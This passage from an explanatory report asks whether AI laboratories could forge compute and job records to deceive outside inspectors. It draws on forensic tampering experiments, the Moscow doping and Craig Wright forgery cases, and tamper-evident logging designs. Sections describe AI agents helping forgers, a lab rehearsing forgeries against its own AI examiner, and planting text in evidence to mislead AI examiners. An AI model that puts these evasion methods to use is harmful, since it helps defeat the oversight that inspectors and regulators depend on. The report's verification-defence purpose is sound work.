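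Nine of the ten checked their work, but only three did so thoroughly, for instance with the timeline programs that examiners use. Checking on the same computer also left new traces. The researchers describe all this as a limited "tampering budget", meaning that forgers spend their time on the records they know and can easily change, and leave the rest. The researchers did not have examiners judge the forgeries, so the study shows how forgeries go wrong but not how often examiners would detect them.

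### Scoring two timestamps for one file

If forgers begin with the evidence that is easiest to change, examiners should give more weight to the evidence that is hardest to change. Vanini and colleagues offer scores to help examiners do this, from 1 for low concern about tampering to 3 for high concern. In one of their examples, a file on an NTFS disk has two creation times, one in the main set of timestamps and one in the name set. Someone has installed and run a forgery tool that can change the main set but not the name set.

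| Factor | Main set | Name set |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility to the user | 1 | 1 |
| Permission to change it | 1 | 1 |
| Editing software on the computer | 3 | 1 |
| Signs that someone used such software | 2 | 1 |
| Encryption | 3 | 3 |
| File format | 3 | 2 |
| Organization of the data | 2 | 2 |

If the two times disagree, the examiner should trust the name set more. Vanini and colleagues advise against adding up the columns, which would give 15 and 11, because they have no data on how much each factor matters and a 3 for visibility does not mean the same as a 3 for permissions. The example suggests another reason. The columns differ in three rows, all because of the same forgery tool, so a total would count that tool three times. The tool provides the editing software, left signs of use, and makes the difficult file format irrelevant.

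Vanini and colleagues designed the scores for ordinary investigations and say that advanced attackers would require finer distinctions. A storage owner can give themselves every permission and use any software, including tools that change both sets of timestamps. Of the seven factors, encryption protects best against such a person, but only if someone else has the key.

### A formal model of tampering

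The experiments show how often certain people failed, but not whether a perfect forgery is possible. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, approach that question with logic. They treat a computer as a set of changing values, of which its programs record only some. The visibility of an action X is the set of stored records that exist because of it:

δX = A′ − A

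A is the set of all stored records before the action, and A′ is the set afterwards. If a door lock logs every unlocking but not how far the door opens, pushing the door wider leaves no record.

Suppose that entering job 48213 creates a row in the table, an entry in an index and a line in the audit log, and that a forger then tries to destroy these records. The destruction is complete if none of them remain, and invisible if it creates no new records.

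| | No record of the job remains | Some records of the job remain |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion leaves no record | Nothing to find | An incomplete set of records, such as an index entry without a row |
| The deletion leaves a record | The record of the deletion | Either of these signs |

Destruction escapes detection only if it is both complete and invisible. Neale and colleagues think this would be very hard on Windows or macOS, which record so much in so many places, but perhaps possible on simpler devices. Changing 4,096 to 512 combines destruction with counterfeiting, their term for adding records of something that did not happen. They define counterfeiting with the same two tests, completeness and invisibility.

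They illustrate the model with a payments database in SQLite. Some transactions are missing and can't be recovered, but gaps in the numbering show that they were deleted. In another row, the payment details look blank, although the date and time are still there. Someone has inserted a zero byte that stops SQLite from displaying the text, but part of the text is still readable in the file.

An examiner using the model has to know which records an action normally leaves, and nobody has the full list for a real server. Neale and colleagues propose checking a selection of expected features and suspecting tampering if the records fail more than half of the checks. They worked through two examples by hand and have not yet measured how often the method is wrong. Other methods are not much closer to practical use. Neale earlier found 27 published techniques for recognizing tampering, but none had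 a publicly available program.

### From students to a state

A government that helped a laboratory hide a training run would have far more resources than these forgers. Ten specialists working full time for three months would put in about 5,000 hours, well over 100 times the most that any student spent in the memory experiment. They would also know how to edit an event log and could practise on copies of the inspector's software.

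It is unclear how much the extra time would help. In the memory experiment, the successful forgers were those who had worked longest, and in the first removal experiment, motivated students with good grades did better. Specialists would avoid most of the mundane failures, such as a blocked tool or a forgotten script. They would still have to find every record that was inconsistent with the forgery, and practice would not enable them to change a copy on somebody else's server. Hösch said in his talk that full control of a disk before anyone secures it is a realistic assumption mainly for secret services, which have the people, experience and money.

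The samples are too small to rule out forgers skilled enough to avoid detection. Examiners caught all eight forgeries in the 2018 experiment, but if 30% of such forgeries could escape detection, examiners would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

The examiners also had advantages that an inspector would lack. They knew which website or server was in question, whereas an inspector with a list of 10,000 jobs would not know which one to suspect. They knew, too, that about half of the images were forged. Suppose an inspector as accurate as the students in the second removal experiment examines 1,000 disks, of which 10 are forged. The inspector would catch nine forgeries and wrongly flag about 140 originals.

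Other differences favour the inspector. A laboratory's records are spread over many machines that people use every day, so a forger has to keep much more consistent than on a single test computer. An inspection team could also spend weeks examining a suspicious server, whereas the students spent hours.

*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering* cites the Moscow doping database as evidence that even states leave traces when they forge data. This is a single case that investigators exposed, and exposed cases never include successful forgeries.

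### AI agents as forgers and examiners

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with AI agents. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, note that work on AI-driven obstruction of forensics is still confined to multimedia. In one study from that field, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people without forensic training judged whether images offered as evidence were AI-generated. Judging images differs from comparing a database with its logs, so these results can't replace the missing experiments with AI agents.

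The student experiments suggest where agents would save a forger time. The students failed largely because they did not know about all the relevant records, made mistakes or ran out of patience. In the timestamp study, the least experienced students caught up with most of the others before starting the forgery, by reading, experimenting and, in some cases, asking AI systems. An agent could also check for contradictions after every change and continue long after a student would have given up. It would be most useful to a storage owner, who can do all this on a copy of the disk without leaving traces on the original.

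Examiners could save time too, since they spent most of their 6 to 11 hours per image searching for inconsistencies. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which language models knew a lot about forensics but failed at tasks with several steps and invented files that were not in the evidence. Models have improved so quickly that these results are a poor guide to current agents. A newer problem is that a forger can plant text in the evidence to mislead an AI examiner.

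A laboratory that forges records has an advantage over the inspector that better AI models would not remove. It can run an AI examiner on the forged records as often as it likes and correct whatever the examiner finds before the inspector arrives, while the inspector cannot rehearse against the forger. This works only for records the laboratory can alter, and only if its examiner looks for the same things as the inspector's.

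## Two exposed forgeries: the Moscow doping database and the Wright disk image

Court cases give some idea of how people forge records when the stakes are high, which the student experiments do not show. They are informative because judges have to explain which evidence supports each finding. In Moscow, a laboratory had to hand over its database to outside inspectors, and someone changed it first, as an AI laboratory might. In London, Craig Wright supported his claim to have invented Bitcoin with a disk image supposedly made in 2007.

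### A database due by 31 December

The Moscow Anti-Doping Laboratory kept its test results in a database called the Laboratory Information Management System (LIMS). In 2016 its former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, publicly described a scheme to protect Russian athletes who doped. When the first test of a sample suggested doping, a deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to "save" the athlete. The staff then reported the sample as negative and falsified the result in the LIMS. Richard McLaren, whom the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appointed to investigate, confirmed the scheme but could not get the laboratory's server data.

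A whistleblower gave WADA a copy of part of the database, covering January 2012 to August 2015. WADA announced in November 2017 that it had the file (WADA, 2017). The Russian authorities therefore knew about this earlier copy for more than a year before they handed over their own version. The copy contained many suspicious initial results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up. To turn these into doping cases, WADA also wanted the original database, the raw data from the testing instruments and the stored samples.

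On 20 September 2018 WADA lifted its suspension of the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA), on condition that WADA received the authentic data by 31 December. RUSADA did not control the data. The Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation had sealed the laboratory in 2016 during a criminal investigation, which gave it the same access to the stored data as an owner would have. In a legal note on the case, WADA (2021) quotes the judges' description of the committee as a police agency under the president's direct control.

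A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December 2018 but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on the conditions of access. A second team worked in the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes. The data came from the LIMS server, a second server called Server One, 19 computers attached to testing instruments, and three disks that the Investigative Committee said it had taken from the laboratory.

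WADA's investigators then examined the data with Eoghan Casey and Thomas Souvignet, forensic scientists at the University of Lausanne. The investigation took more than 6,000 hours and led to a case before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), whose award sets out the evidence in detail.

### A month of changes

The LIMS ran on MySQL and kept its tables in an older format, MyISAM, which has no undo or redo log. The LIMS did have a user log, a table that recorded who did what and when. The server also kept a history of the commands its administrator typed.

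On 17 December, the day the first team landed, the laboratory's system administrator, Evgeny Mochalov, set the LIMS server's clock back to 12 November 2015, a date shortly after Rodchenkov's resignation. While the clock was wrong, someone edited and deleted database files. Mochalov also deleted more than 450 database backups from 2016 and ran a command that filled the disk's free space with zeros, which may have taken as long as 2 hours and 50 minutes. He then set the clock to 11 August 2015, when Rodchenkov was still the director, formatted the server's second disk and removed the incriminating commands from the command history.

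Between 1 and 9 January 2019, almost 20,000 files and folders disappeared from the LIMS server and the instrument computers. On 8 January, two days before the second team arrived, Mochalov set the clock to 23 May 2015 and replaced the whole database with another version. He deleted more than 600 database files and used a timestamp tool and several scripts to give other files older dates. WADA's investigators concluded that this made the replacement look as if it had been on the server since May 2015. When he tried to return the clock to 8 January, he confused the day and the month and set it to 1 August.

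The changes continued while WADA's team was in the building. The Russian side warned that Server One might not restart if the team removed the disks, and offered to transfer the contents to a new server. On 16 January, the day the transfer finished, Mochalov set Server One's clock back to August 2015 and formatted one of its disks. Someone also overwrote the free space on another disk with zeros.

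| Alteration | Trace on the disks |
|---|---|
| Setting the clock back | A command that changed the date to 11 August 2015 |
| Returning the clock to the wrong date | A system date almost seven months in the future |
| Backdating database tables | Deleted scripts that exported the tables and re-imported them while the clock was wrong |
| Deleting more than 450 backups | The names of the backups and a deletion date of 17 December 2018 |
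| Erasing files on Server One and removing the commands | The erasing program, in free space on the LIMS server |
| Supplying an empty second disk | Records that the server had used a second disk on 15 December |
| Changing test results | Deleted backups from 6 and 9 January, with different results |

The scripts, like many of the other traces, were recovered from free space. Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019), a news site's account of WADA's 89-page report on the data, quotes the report's finding that Russia never explained the scripts. The forger had produced plausible dates by setting the clock back, but the scripts recorded the method.

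The two January backups, made three days apart, differ in the records of individual athletes. The recorded ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone in a female track and field athlete's sample fell from more than 4:1 to 2.3:1, which was low enough to avoid further investigation. A confirmed finding of furosemide, a banned drug that can hide other doping, disappeared from a skater's record, as did a confirmed testosterone ratio of more than 7:1 from a curler's. The PDF files with the skater's and curler's test charts also showed signs of editing.

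The evidence about the second disk was weaker. The disk contained only zeros when WADA copied it, although the server had used a second disk at least three times between January 2016 and December 2018. The Lausanne experts found no command that explained the zeros and could not say how they got there. Mochalov may have wiped the disk, or the laboratory may have replaced it with an empty one.

### Three rewritten messages

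Laboratory staff could also send each other messages through the LIMS, which had stored 11,227 of them. In August 2019 Russia's sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, told WADA that some of these messages incriminated Rodchenkov and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky. In them, the two men appeared to discuss extorting money from athletes by threatening to falsify their results. If the messages were genuine, they would explain why the whistleblower's copy contained suspicious results that the laboratory's database did not.

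WADA's experts found that someone had rewritten three innocent messages. On 2 July 2013 Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who was in charge of receiving samples, wrote to Sobolevsky, "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the database WADA received, this had become a long message from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov about making samples look dirty and collecting "bonuses". Sobolevsky's short reply to Kudryavtsev had become a reassuring answer from Rodchenkov.

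| Message number | Time in the whistleblower's copy | Time in the database WADA received |
|---|---|---|
| 309 | 10:55:09 | 11:05:13 |
| 311 | 10:59:06 | 15:36:06 |

The new times exposed the forgery because they did not fit the message numbers. The LIMS numbered messages in the order people sent them, so message 310 presumably dated from between 10:55 and 10:59. After the edit, message 309 had a later time than message 310. This was visible in the laboratory's own database, and the experts found no other messages out of order.

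The user log was more direct evidence because it contained the original text. Someone had deleted the log's entries about messages, but the experts carved an older version from the disk. All three messages in that version differed from those in the database.

The length of the new text left a third trace. Each rewritten message was too long for the original's space, so MySQL split it and stored part elsewhere in the file. No other message was split, as one would expect if staff normally wrote a message once and never edited it. Changing job 48213 from 4,096 chips to 512 would not leave this trace, since the new number takes up the same space as the old one.

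The experts used the order in which MySQL had written and deleted data in the message file to date the changes to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019. The Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory during that time, and nobody had logged in remotely since June 2016. That made it very hard to blame Rodchenkov, who had resigned in 2015.

### What the whistleblower's copy added

The experts could prove from the disks alone that someone had rewritten three messages, changed three athletes' results and repeatedly falsified the server's clock. They saw the full extent of the editing only when they compared the database with the whistleblower's copy.

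| Finding | Evidence it rested on |
|---|---|
| False clock settings, deleted backups and overwritten free space | The laboratory's disks |
| Changed results of three athletes | The laboratory's disks |
| 3 rewritten messages | The laboratory's disks |
| 10 added messages | Comparison with the earlier copy |
| 25 removed messages | Comparison with the earlier copy |
| 245 samples whose suspicious results had disappeared | Comparison with the earlier copy |

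The 25 removed messages implicated Kudryavtsev in falsifying records and swapping samples. He had denied Rodchenkov's account as a witness in several other cases. Another 328 samples had findings in both versions of the database, but the details differed.

The comparison also suggested how the forgers had chosen what to delete. McLaren had published some of his evidence online, with sample numbers. In one series of samples from 2012, the earlier copy contained 55 suspicious results. The database WADA received was missing the 38 that McLaren had published but still contained the 17 he had not. WADA's report concluded that the forgers might have used his list as a guide. If so, they deleted the results they knew inspectors could look up and overlooked the rest, much as the students concentrated on the records they knew about.

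The forgers could not change WADA's copy, and WADA's compliance committee believed they planted the messages to discredit that copy. If Rodchenkov had been inventing positive results to extort money, a database from his time would naturally contain results that a corrected one did not.

RUSADA also attacked the copy through its forensic expert, Paul Wang, who pointed out that WADA had no documents showing how the whistleblower had made or stored it. WADA had also withheld some of the files to protect a confidential witness. Wang argued that the whole investigation depended on the copy, which might itself be a forgery. The objection has some force, because a difference between two versions does not by itself show which one is false.

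The Court of Arbitration for Sport answered that WADA had proved enough tampering from the disks alone. The proof that three messages had been rewritten did not depend on the copy, so the judges were willing to use the copy to assess the other 35. WADA had held it since October 2017, more than a year before the edits, and deleted data on the laboratory's disks also matched it. WADA's lawyer asked Wang how messages from the copy could have got into the deleted data if they had never been in the LIMS. Wang first suggested that the whistleblower might have put them there, which nobody in the case believed possible, and then said, "I don't have any explanation."

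Dmitry Kovalev, one of the Russian forensic experts, had said that the messages were identical in every version of the database on the server, including the recovered ones. Under cross-examination he accepted that this was true only of the current rows. The deleted rows, which WADA's experts had relied on, were different.

### The Russian explanations

RUSADA's lawyers did not deny most of what Mochalov had done. They said the Russian experts had found the same traces, but argued that he had been keeping an unstable system running. Each explanation made his actions sound like ordinary maintenance, and most could be checked against other evidence.

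| Explanation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Mochalov deleted the backups to free up space, after copying them to his work computer | About 93% of the disk was already free, and the image of his computer had no trace of the copies |
| He wrote the zeros to test the disk's speed | A speed test does not require a command that destroys deleted data |
| He set the clock back to cure faults in the database | A report by the security company Kaspersky, which RUSADA itself submitted, found no sign of instability |
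| He removed commands from the history so that he would not repeat them by accident | This does not explain why he ran them |
| He accidentally overwrote the database on 22 December and restored it on 8 January from a backup | WADA asked for the disks on which he had kept the backup, but it was not among the data Russia supplied |
| The missing files were part of a clear-out at the start of every year | The disks had no traces of similar clear-outs in earlier years |
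| No test results changed | The backups from 6 and 9 January contain different results |

Mochalov gave a written statement but did not appear at the hearing. RUSADA's side said he had severe pneumonia but offered no medical evidence. The judges gave his statement very little weight because WADA's lawyers could not question him. They gave no more weight to the Russian experts' account of his motives, because it came from him.

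The judges considered one non-technical fact sufficient to reject his explanations: nobody had told WADA's team about any of this work, although the two sides had corresponded for months about preserving the data. An administrator who had accidentally overwritten the database three weeks before an inspection would have had every reason to say so.

In October 2019 the Russian side supplied more data to support its case, including what it described as copies of Mochalov's computer and of a test server. WADA's experts found signs that someone had altered this material only days earlier. It contained fabricated database backups that included the planted messages. RUSADA did not rely on the material at the hearing.

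The three disks from the Investigative Committee had a similar problem. The Russian side said the LIMS server had used them constantly, but WADA's investigators found that all activity on each disk had creation timestamps from a single day. The judges did not need this evidence because neither side relied substantially on the disks.

The rules required WADA to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, but the judges found that it had also met the stricter standard of Swiss law. WADA did not allege that RUSADA had taken part in the tampering, but RUSADA was still in breach because it had undertaken to ensure that WADA received authentic data. The judges restricted Russia's participation in major sporting events for two years, half as long as WADA had requested.

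### What the investigators could not recover

Proving that someone had altered the Moscow database was easier than restoring it. WADA had identified 298 athletes with suspicious samples. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, the deletions and changes had "materially prejudiced" the cases against 145 of them.

Some of this damage was done before the rush that preceded the inspection. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted WADA's compliance committee as finding that some suspicious results and the evidence for them had disappeared in 2016 or 2017. More than 1,250 backups from 2014 and 2015 had a deletion date of 29 June 2016, about a week after the Investigative Committee secured the laboratory. They could have shown the database as it was before most of the editing.

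What remained on the disks depended on chance. In two cases involving biathletes, a user called "Quantum" had deleted the folders with the raw data in July 2016, but WADA's investigators recovered raw data and the missing PDF reports. The PDFs had signs of editing that made the results look negative. But on Server One, overwriting with zeros had destroyed whatever was in the free space, and the compliance committee could not tell what the administrator had erased. The Lausanne experts also had no forensic method for detecting manipulation of a raw data file, so even an intact file could have been altered.

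The investigation still led to 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes, with four cases undecided, according to the Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned* reports that WADA credited the recovery of large amounts of manipulated or deleted data. In athletics, the cases rested on both forensic data and whistleblower testimony, as the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* explains.

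The figure of 145 may overstate what was lost for good, because WADA calculated it in 2019 and continued to work on the data and stored samples for years. The athletes who received sanctions need not all have been among the original 298, so subtracting 291 from 298 does not show that only seven athletes escaped.

### A disk image said to date from 2007

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin. Satoshi published the paper that introduced Bitcoin, known as the white paper, on 31 October 2008. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the High Court in London to rule that Wright was not Satoshi. The trial ran from 5 February to 14 March 2024.

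Wright initially relied on 107 main documents. COPA's forensic expert, Patrick Madden, examined them and reported on 1 September 2023. His report, the first of six, was about 970 pages long with its appendices, according to the judgment's section *Service of Madden1, and further applications*.

One possible defence was that other people had changed the files. In October 2023 Wright's lawyers supplied a spreadsheet of where his documents had come from and who had handled them. *Dr Wright's Chain of Custody information*, another part of the judgment, says the spreadsheet's overall effect was to suggest that others had since used or accessed most of the documents. This kind of explanation is hard to disprove for an ordinary office file, which may pass through many computers and pick up new metadata on the way.

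Wright later obtained permission to rely on additional documents, including the BDO Drive, a disk image named after the accounting firm BDO. He presented it as a time capsule from 31 October 2007, exactly a year before the white paper. COPA alleged that the image and 17 other documents on the same Samsung drive were forgeries, as the judge recounts in *The Forgery Allegations in relation to the Additional Documents*.

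A disk image presented as a time capsule is more persuasive than a loose file, because everything in it should be at least as old as the date it was sealed. It is also easier to disprove, because an image unchanged since October 2007 cannot contain a file, timestamp or program version from a later date. A single reliable trace of later editing would refute the claim about the whole image. Having claimed that the image was untouched, its owner could not attribute the trace to years of ordinary use.

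Such traces are in the image itself, so an examiner needs a complete copy of it, not just documents its owner selected. COPA repeatedly asked for forensic images and got no response until the judge ordered Wright to provide an image of the BDO Drive. Mellor (2024) also remarked in *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Craig Steven Wright* on how much of Wright's material arrived after Madden's first report, some of it during the trial.

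Wright also relied on files written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, as evidence that he had written the white paper. He had an account with Overleaf, a website for writing LaTeX documents. He could give a file on his own disk any date he liked, but Overleaf records when a project's text changes and keeps that history on its own servers, where he could not rewrite it from his own computer. The judgment has a section on his efforts to avoid handing over the metadata, and further Overleaf material reached the other side on 16 February, at the end of the second week of the trial.

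The content of the LaTeX files was also evidence. LaTeX documents often use add-on packages, and a document from 2008 cannot use a feature that did not yet exist. Under the heading "Impossibility", Mellor examines six features of Wright's files, including the packages unicode-math and luacode. Setting the clock back before creating a file does not remove this kind of evidence. To avoid leaving it, a forger would have to know the history of every piece of software the file depends on.

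Mellor rejected Wright's claim and found that he had "lied to the Court extensively and repeatedly", mostly about documents he had forged.

### The forgeries that nobody reports

Both cases became public because the forgeries were detected. If another laboratory altered its database and nobody noticed, no court would have described its methods. Case reports therefore show which mistakes expose forgers but cannot be used to estimate how often forgers are caught.

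Suppose 100 people forge records, and 60 of them make a mistake with the computer's clock. Investigators catch six of those 60 and none of the other 40. Every forgery in the case reports then involves a clock mistake, but 54 of the 60 people who made one got away with it. Because the reports leave out those 54 and the 40 who made no such mistake, a reader might wrongly conclude that clock mistakes usually expose a forgery.

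Investigators also examined the known cases unusually closely. WADA had a copy of the database and good reason to expect tampering before its team arrived in Moscow. COPA was fighting a major lawsuit and could pay an expert to write six reports. An inspector with dozens of sites to visit and no particular suspicion would not spend 6,000 hours on one of them. Haste may also have made the Moscow forgery easier to detect. AP (2019) described people working around the clock to change the data while WADA's experts were on their way. With another month, a forger might have noticed the scripts in the free space.

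The same bias applies within each case, because the list of alterations includes only those that the investigators found. WADA's compliance committee wrote that the attempt to backdate the changes of 17 December to 2015 "almost worked". Any alteration on those disks that went undetected would be missing from the award.

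## What theory says about erasing and preserving traces

With more time, the Moscow administrator might have erased his scripts and then the traces of erasing them. Whether a forger could ever finish such work depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The examiner sees only the stored bits.
2. Some honest history would have produced those bits.
3. The forger can produce the same bits.

If all three hold, the forged disk is identical to an honest one, so any test of the bits that flags one would also flag the other. Even better software or a more skilled examiner could not distinguish them from the bits alone.

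A forger doesn't have to copy one particular honest disk. It is enough if forged disks look like honest ones as a group, which limits every possible test:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ Δ

Δ is the statistical distance between forged and honest disks. It is 0 if the two follow exactly the same pattern and 1 if they never look alike. If Δ is 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 2% of honest disks can catch at most 12% of forged ones.

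A storage owner can bring Δ close to 0 for the database files alone by replaying an altered log from an old backup. But any of the argument's premises can be false.

### What the examiner knows besides the bits

If an inspector already has a digest or copy from before the edit, as WADA did in the Moscow case, the forgery must also match that record, which the forger has no access to.

Storage hardware also keeps traces of past use. Flash chips may retain superseded data, and many drives count their operating hours and the amount of data written. A drive that supposedly held a busy database for three years should not have run for only 200 hours. A storage owner can put forged files on an old drive, but its counters would also have to fit the false history. This evidence is difficult to read and depends on the manufacturer's software, so it is a weaker safeguard than an outside copy.

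### Possible and probable histories

Some forged records have no possible honest history, such as a document dated 2008 that uses a later software feature.

Other records could have an honest history, but an unlikely one. Suppose one honest laboratory in 1,000 would lose exactly the snapshots from 3 to 23 March, while one forger in five would destroy them. If 1% of laboratories forge their records, the missing snapshots raise the probability of forgery from 1% to about 67%. That may justify further inspection, but an accusation would need more evidence. If the forger instead leaves bits that honest laboratories produce just as often, the probability stays at 1%.

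### What a forger may lack

Forgers often run out of time or overlook a copy of the old record, but an inspector can't count on either when the forger is a state.

If every entry has a tag that depends on a secret key, and nobody has the key any more, extra time and staff will not help the forger. The forger cannot reach an outside copy either. The designs that preserve evidence best therefore rely on a missing key or an outside copy. We look first at designs that make the forger's work easier.

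### Storage that hides its history

A data structure is history-independent if its stored form reveals nothing about past operations beyond its current contents. More exactly, take any two series of operations, X and Y, that end with the same contents. For every possible arrangement m of the stored bits:

Pr(m after X) = Pr(m after Y)

A simple example is a job list in numerical order, with a fixed-size slot for each job and zeros in the unused slots. Changing job 48213 from 4,096 chips to 512 leaves the same bytes as entering 512 on 3 March would have. The list contains no old version of the row and no transaction number from 24 March, so the second and third premises hold without any effort by the forger.

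Keeping such a list in order is slow, because adding a job can mean moving every later one. *Anti-persistence* (Naor and Teague, 2001) described faster structures, including a hash table. A hash table computes each item's slot from the item itself and tries another slot if that one is full. Suppose jobs 48213 and 48219 both belong in slot 5. In an ordinary table, the first to arrive gets the slot, so the layout shows which came first. A history-independent table uses a fixed rule instead, such as always giving slot 5 to the lower job number.

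Computer scientists distinguish a weak form of history independence, which protects against an observer who sees the storage once, from a strong form, which protects against one who sees it several times. The difference matters if a structure uses a random layout and reshuffles it with every change. A single look then reveals nothing about earlier changes, but two looks at the same contents in different layouts show that somebody changed something in between.

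Even strong history independence can't hide a change in the contents. An inspector who saw the value 4,096 on 20 March and 512 on 10 April still knows that it changed. The design removes the traces on the disk, but comparing an earlier copy with the current contents still reveals the change.

*Anti-Persistence on Persistent Storage* (Bender, Berry and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to databases with a history-independent alternative to the B-tree, the usual index structure. Such an index would have no stale entry for 4,096. In a talk on the work, Bender and colleagues cited Microsoft Word's old "Fast Save" feature as an example of the privacy problem. Fast Save added edits to the end of the file, and between 10% and 30% of Word documents online contained such data.

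A complete database is harder to make history-independent than an index because its transaction log lists recent changes, which the definition forbids. One answer is a system that can quickly erase these traces before it is observed. Such a system would suit a company worried about stolen laptops, but also a laboratory that wants to hide edits before a scheduled inspection.

Stahlberg and colleagues added secure deletion to MySQL, a more modest way than history independence to remove remnants from an existing database. Both techniques show that designers can choose whether a system leaves remnants. *Securing history* (Miklau, Levine and Stahlberg, 2007) draws the same conclusion and describes a balance between privacy and accountability. Designers can control how long a system retains its history and who can recover it. A laboratory could adopt secure deletion for respectable reasons and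 thereby destroy much of the evidence that an examiner would carve from its disks.

### Keys that the server erases

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the server adds a tag to each log entry, a forger without the key can't produce a valid tag for a changed entry. But the server has to store the key to tag new entries, and a system administrator can read it.

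Bellare and Yee (2001), whose first version dates from 1998, applied a solution to this problem to access logs. It uses a series of keys, with each key computed from the one before. With one key a day, the scheme could work like this:

tag = MAC(key of the day, entry number and contents)

next key = H(current key)

H is a hash function, so computing the next key is easy but recovering the previous one is infeasible. At midnight the server computes the new key and erases the old one. An outside verifier keeps a copy of the first key and can compute all the others from it.

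Suppose an intruder takes over the server on 24 March and finds that day's key. The intruder can forge entries from then on, but can't forge the tag on job 48213, because it depends on the key of 3 March, 21 steps back. This protection of entries made before a break-in is called forward integrity. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also makes the earlier entries unreadable to the intruder.

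Forward integrity helps a laboratory detect tampering by an intruder much more than it helps an inspector detect tampering by the laboratory. The scheme assumes that the server worked as intended until the break-in and actually erased its keys. A laboratory that planned to forge records could save the first key on a USB stick in January and use it in April to compute every later key. To prevent this, someone other than the laboratory would have to control the device that creates and erases the keys.

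The outside verifier can also forge entries, since it has the first key. A laboratory accused of tampering could reply that the inspector wrote the incriminating entry. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the signer uses a private key, and the matching public key that everyone else uses can check signatures but not create them. The signer can also change private keys over time and erase the old ones.

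### A chain of four entries

A hash chain links each entry to all the entries before it. Each digest covers the new entry and the previous digest:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. A real system would use a hash function such as SHA-256, whose digests have 256 bits. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy function that uses only the number of chips:

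hᵢ = (31 × hᵢ₋₁ + chips) mod 9,973

"Mod 9,973" means the remainder after division by 9,973. With h₀ = 1, the first digest is 31 × 1 + 256 = 287. The third is 2,484, the remainder when 31 × 9,921 + 4,096 = 311,647 is divided by 9,973.

| Job | Chips | Original digest | Digest after changing 4,096 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48211 | 256 | 287 | 287 |
| 48212 | 1,024 | 9,921 | 9,921 |
| 48213 | 4,096 | 2,484 | 8,873 |
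| 48214 | 128 | 7,321 | 5,920 |

If the forger changes only the number of chips, the stored digest of 2,484 no longer matches the entry. A careful forger also recomputes the last two digests as 8,873 and 5,920, which makes the chain consistent again. An ordinary computer can recompute the digests for a list of 10,000 jobs in well under a second. A hash chain kept only inside the laboratory therefore does little to stop a storage owner.

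The result changes if the inspector received the digest 7,321 before 24 March. Giving a digest to an outside party is called anchoring. In April the inspector recomputes the chain over the same four entries, gets 5,920 and knows that at least one of them has changed. Later jobs don't affect the comparison, because they come after the anchored digest. Anchoring a chain therefore works for a database in daily use, unlike anchoring a digest of the whole file. The drawback is that nobody may overwrite an old entry, even to correct it. The laboratory has to add the correction as a new entry, where an inspector can see it.

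The toy function also shows why the choice of hash function matters. A forger could keep 512 chips for job 48213 and change job 48214 from 128 chips to 1,529, and the final digest would be 7,321 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

A program also needs to join the fields of an entry carefully before hashing them. If it writes the job number and the number of chips one after the other, job 48213 with 4,096 chips and job 4821 with 34,096 chips both become 482134096, so they have the same digest. Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, warns that hashing several columns of a row is subtler than it sounds. Instead of a home-made method, he recommends SequenceHash, which was published in October 2026 for hashing several items together.

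The inspector can use a digest to confirm a guess at the old figure, even though the digest doesn't contain it. If the inspector suspects that only the number of chips for job 48213 has changed, a computer can try every number from 1 to 100,000. With a real hash function, only the original number, 4,096, would reproduce the anchored digest. The method fails if the forger also changed something unguessable, such as a long random value in the entry.

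### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check one job in a hash chain, an inspector needs every entry, or at least its digest, from that job to the next anchored digest. A laboratory may not want to reveal so much. A Merkle tree solves this by combining digests in pairs. For the same four jobs, let a, b, c and d be the digests of the individual entries:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

The inspector needs to hold only the root. To prove that the list contains job 48213 with an entry of 4,096 chips, the laboratory supplies the entry, the digest d and the combined digest H(a, b). The inspector computes c from the entry, hashes c with d, and then hashes H(a, b) with the result. If this gives the root the inspector holds, the entry is the one the laboratory had when it handed over the root.

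The proof contains about log₂ n digests for a list of n entries. A list of 10,000 jobs needs 14 digests, or 448 bytes with SHA-256, and a list of a million needs 20. The other jobs stay confidential as long as each entry contains a random value. Without one, the inspector could guess the number of chips in job 48214 and check the guess against d.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) applies this principle to a log kept by an untrusted logger. Clients send the logger events, and auditors challenge it to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. In the example, suppose the inspector holds H(a, b) from when the list had only two jobs. The laboratory later presents the root for four jobs and supplies H(c, d). If H(H(a, b), H(c, d)) equals the new root, the laboratory has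 added to the old list without changing it.

Crosby and Wallach's log is fast enough for the example database. According to their slides, it handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second. Logging the database's 8,000 daily transactions at that event rate would take less than five seconds.

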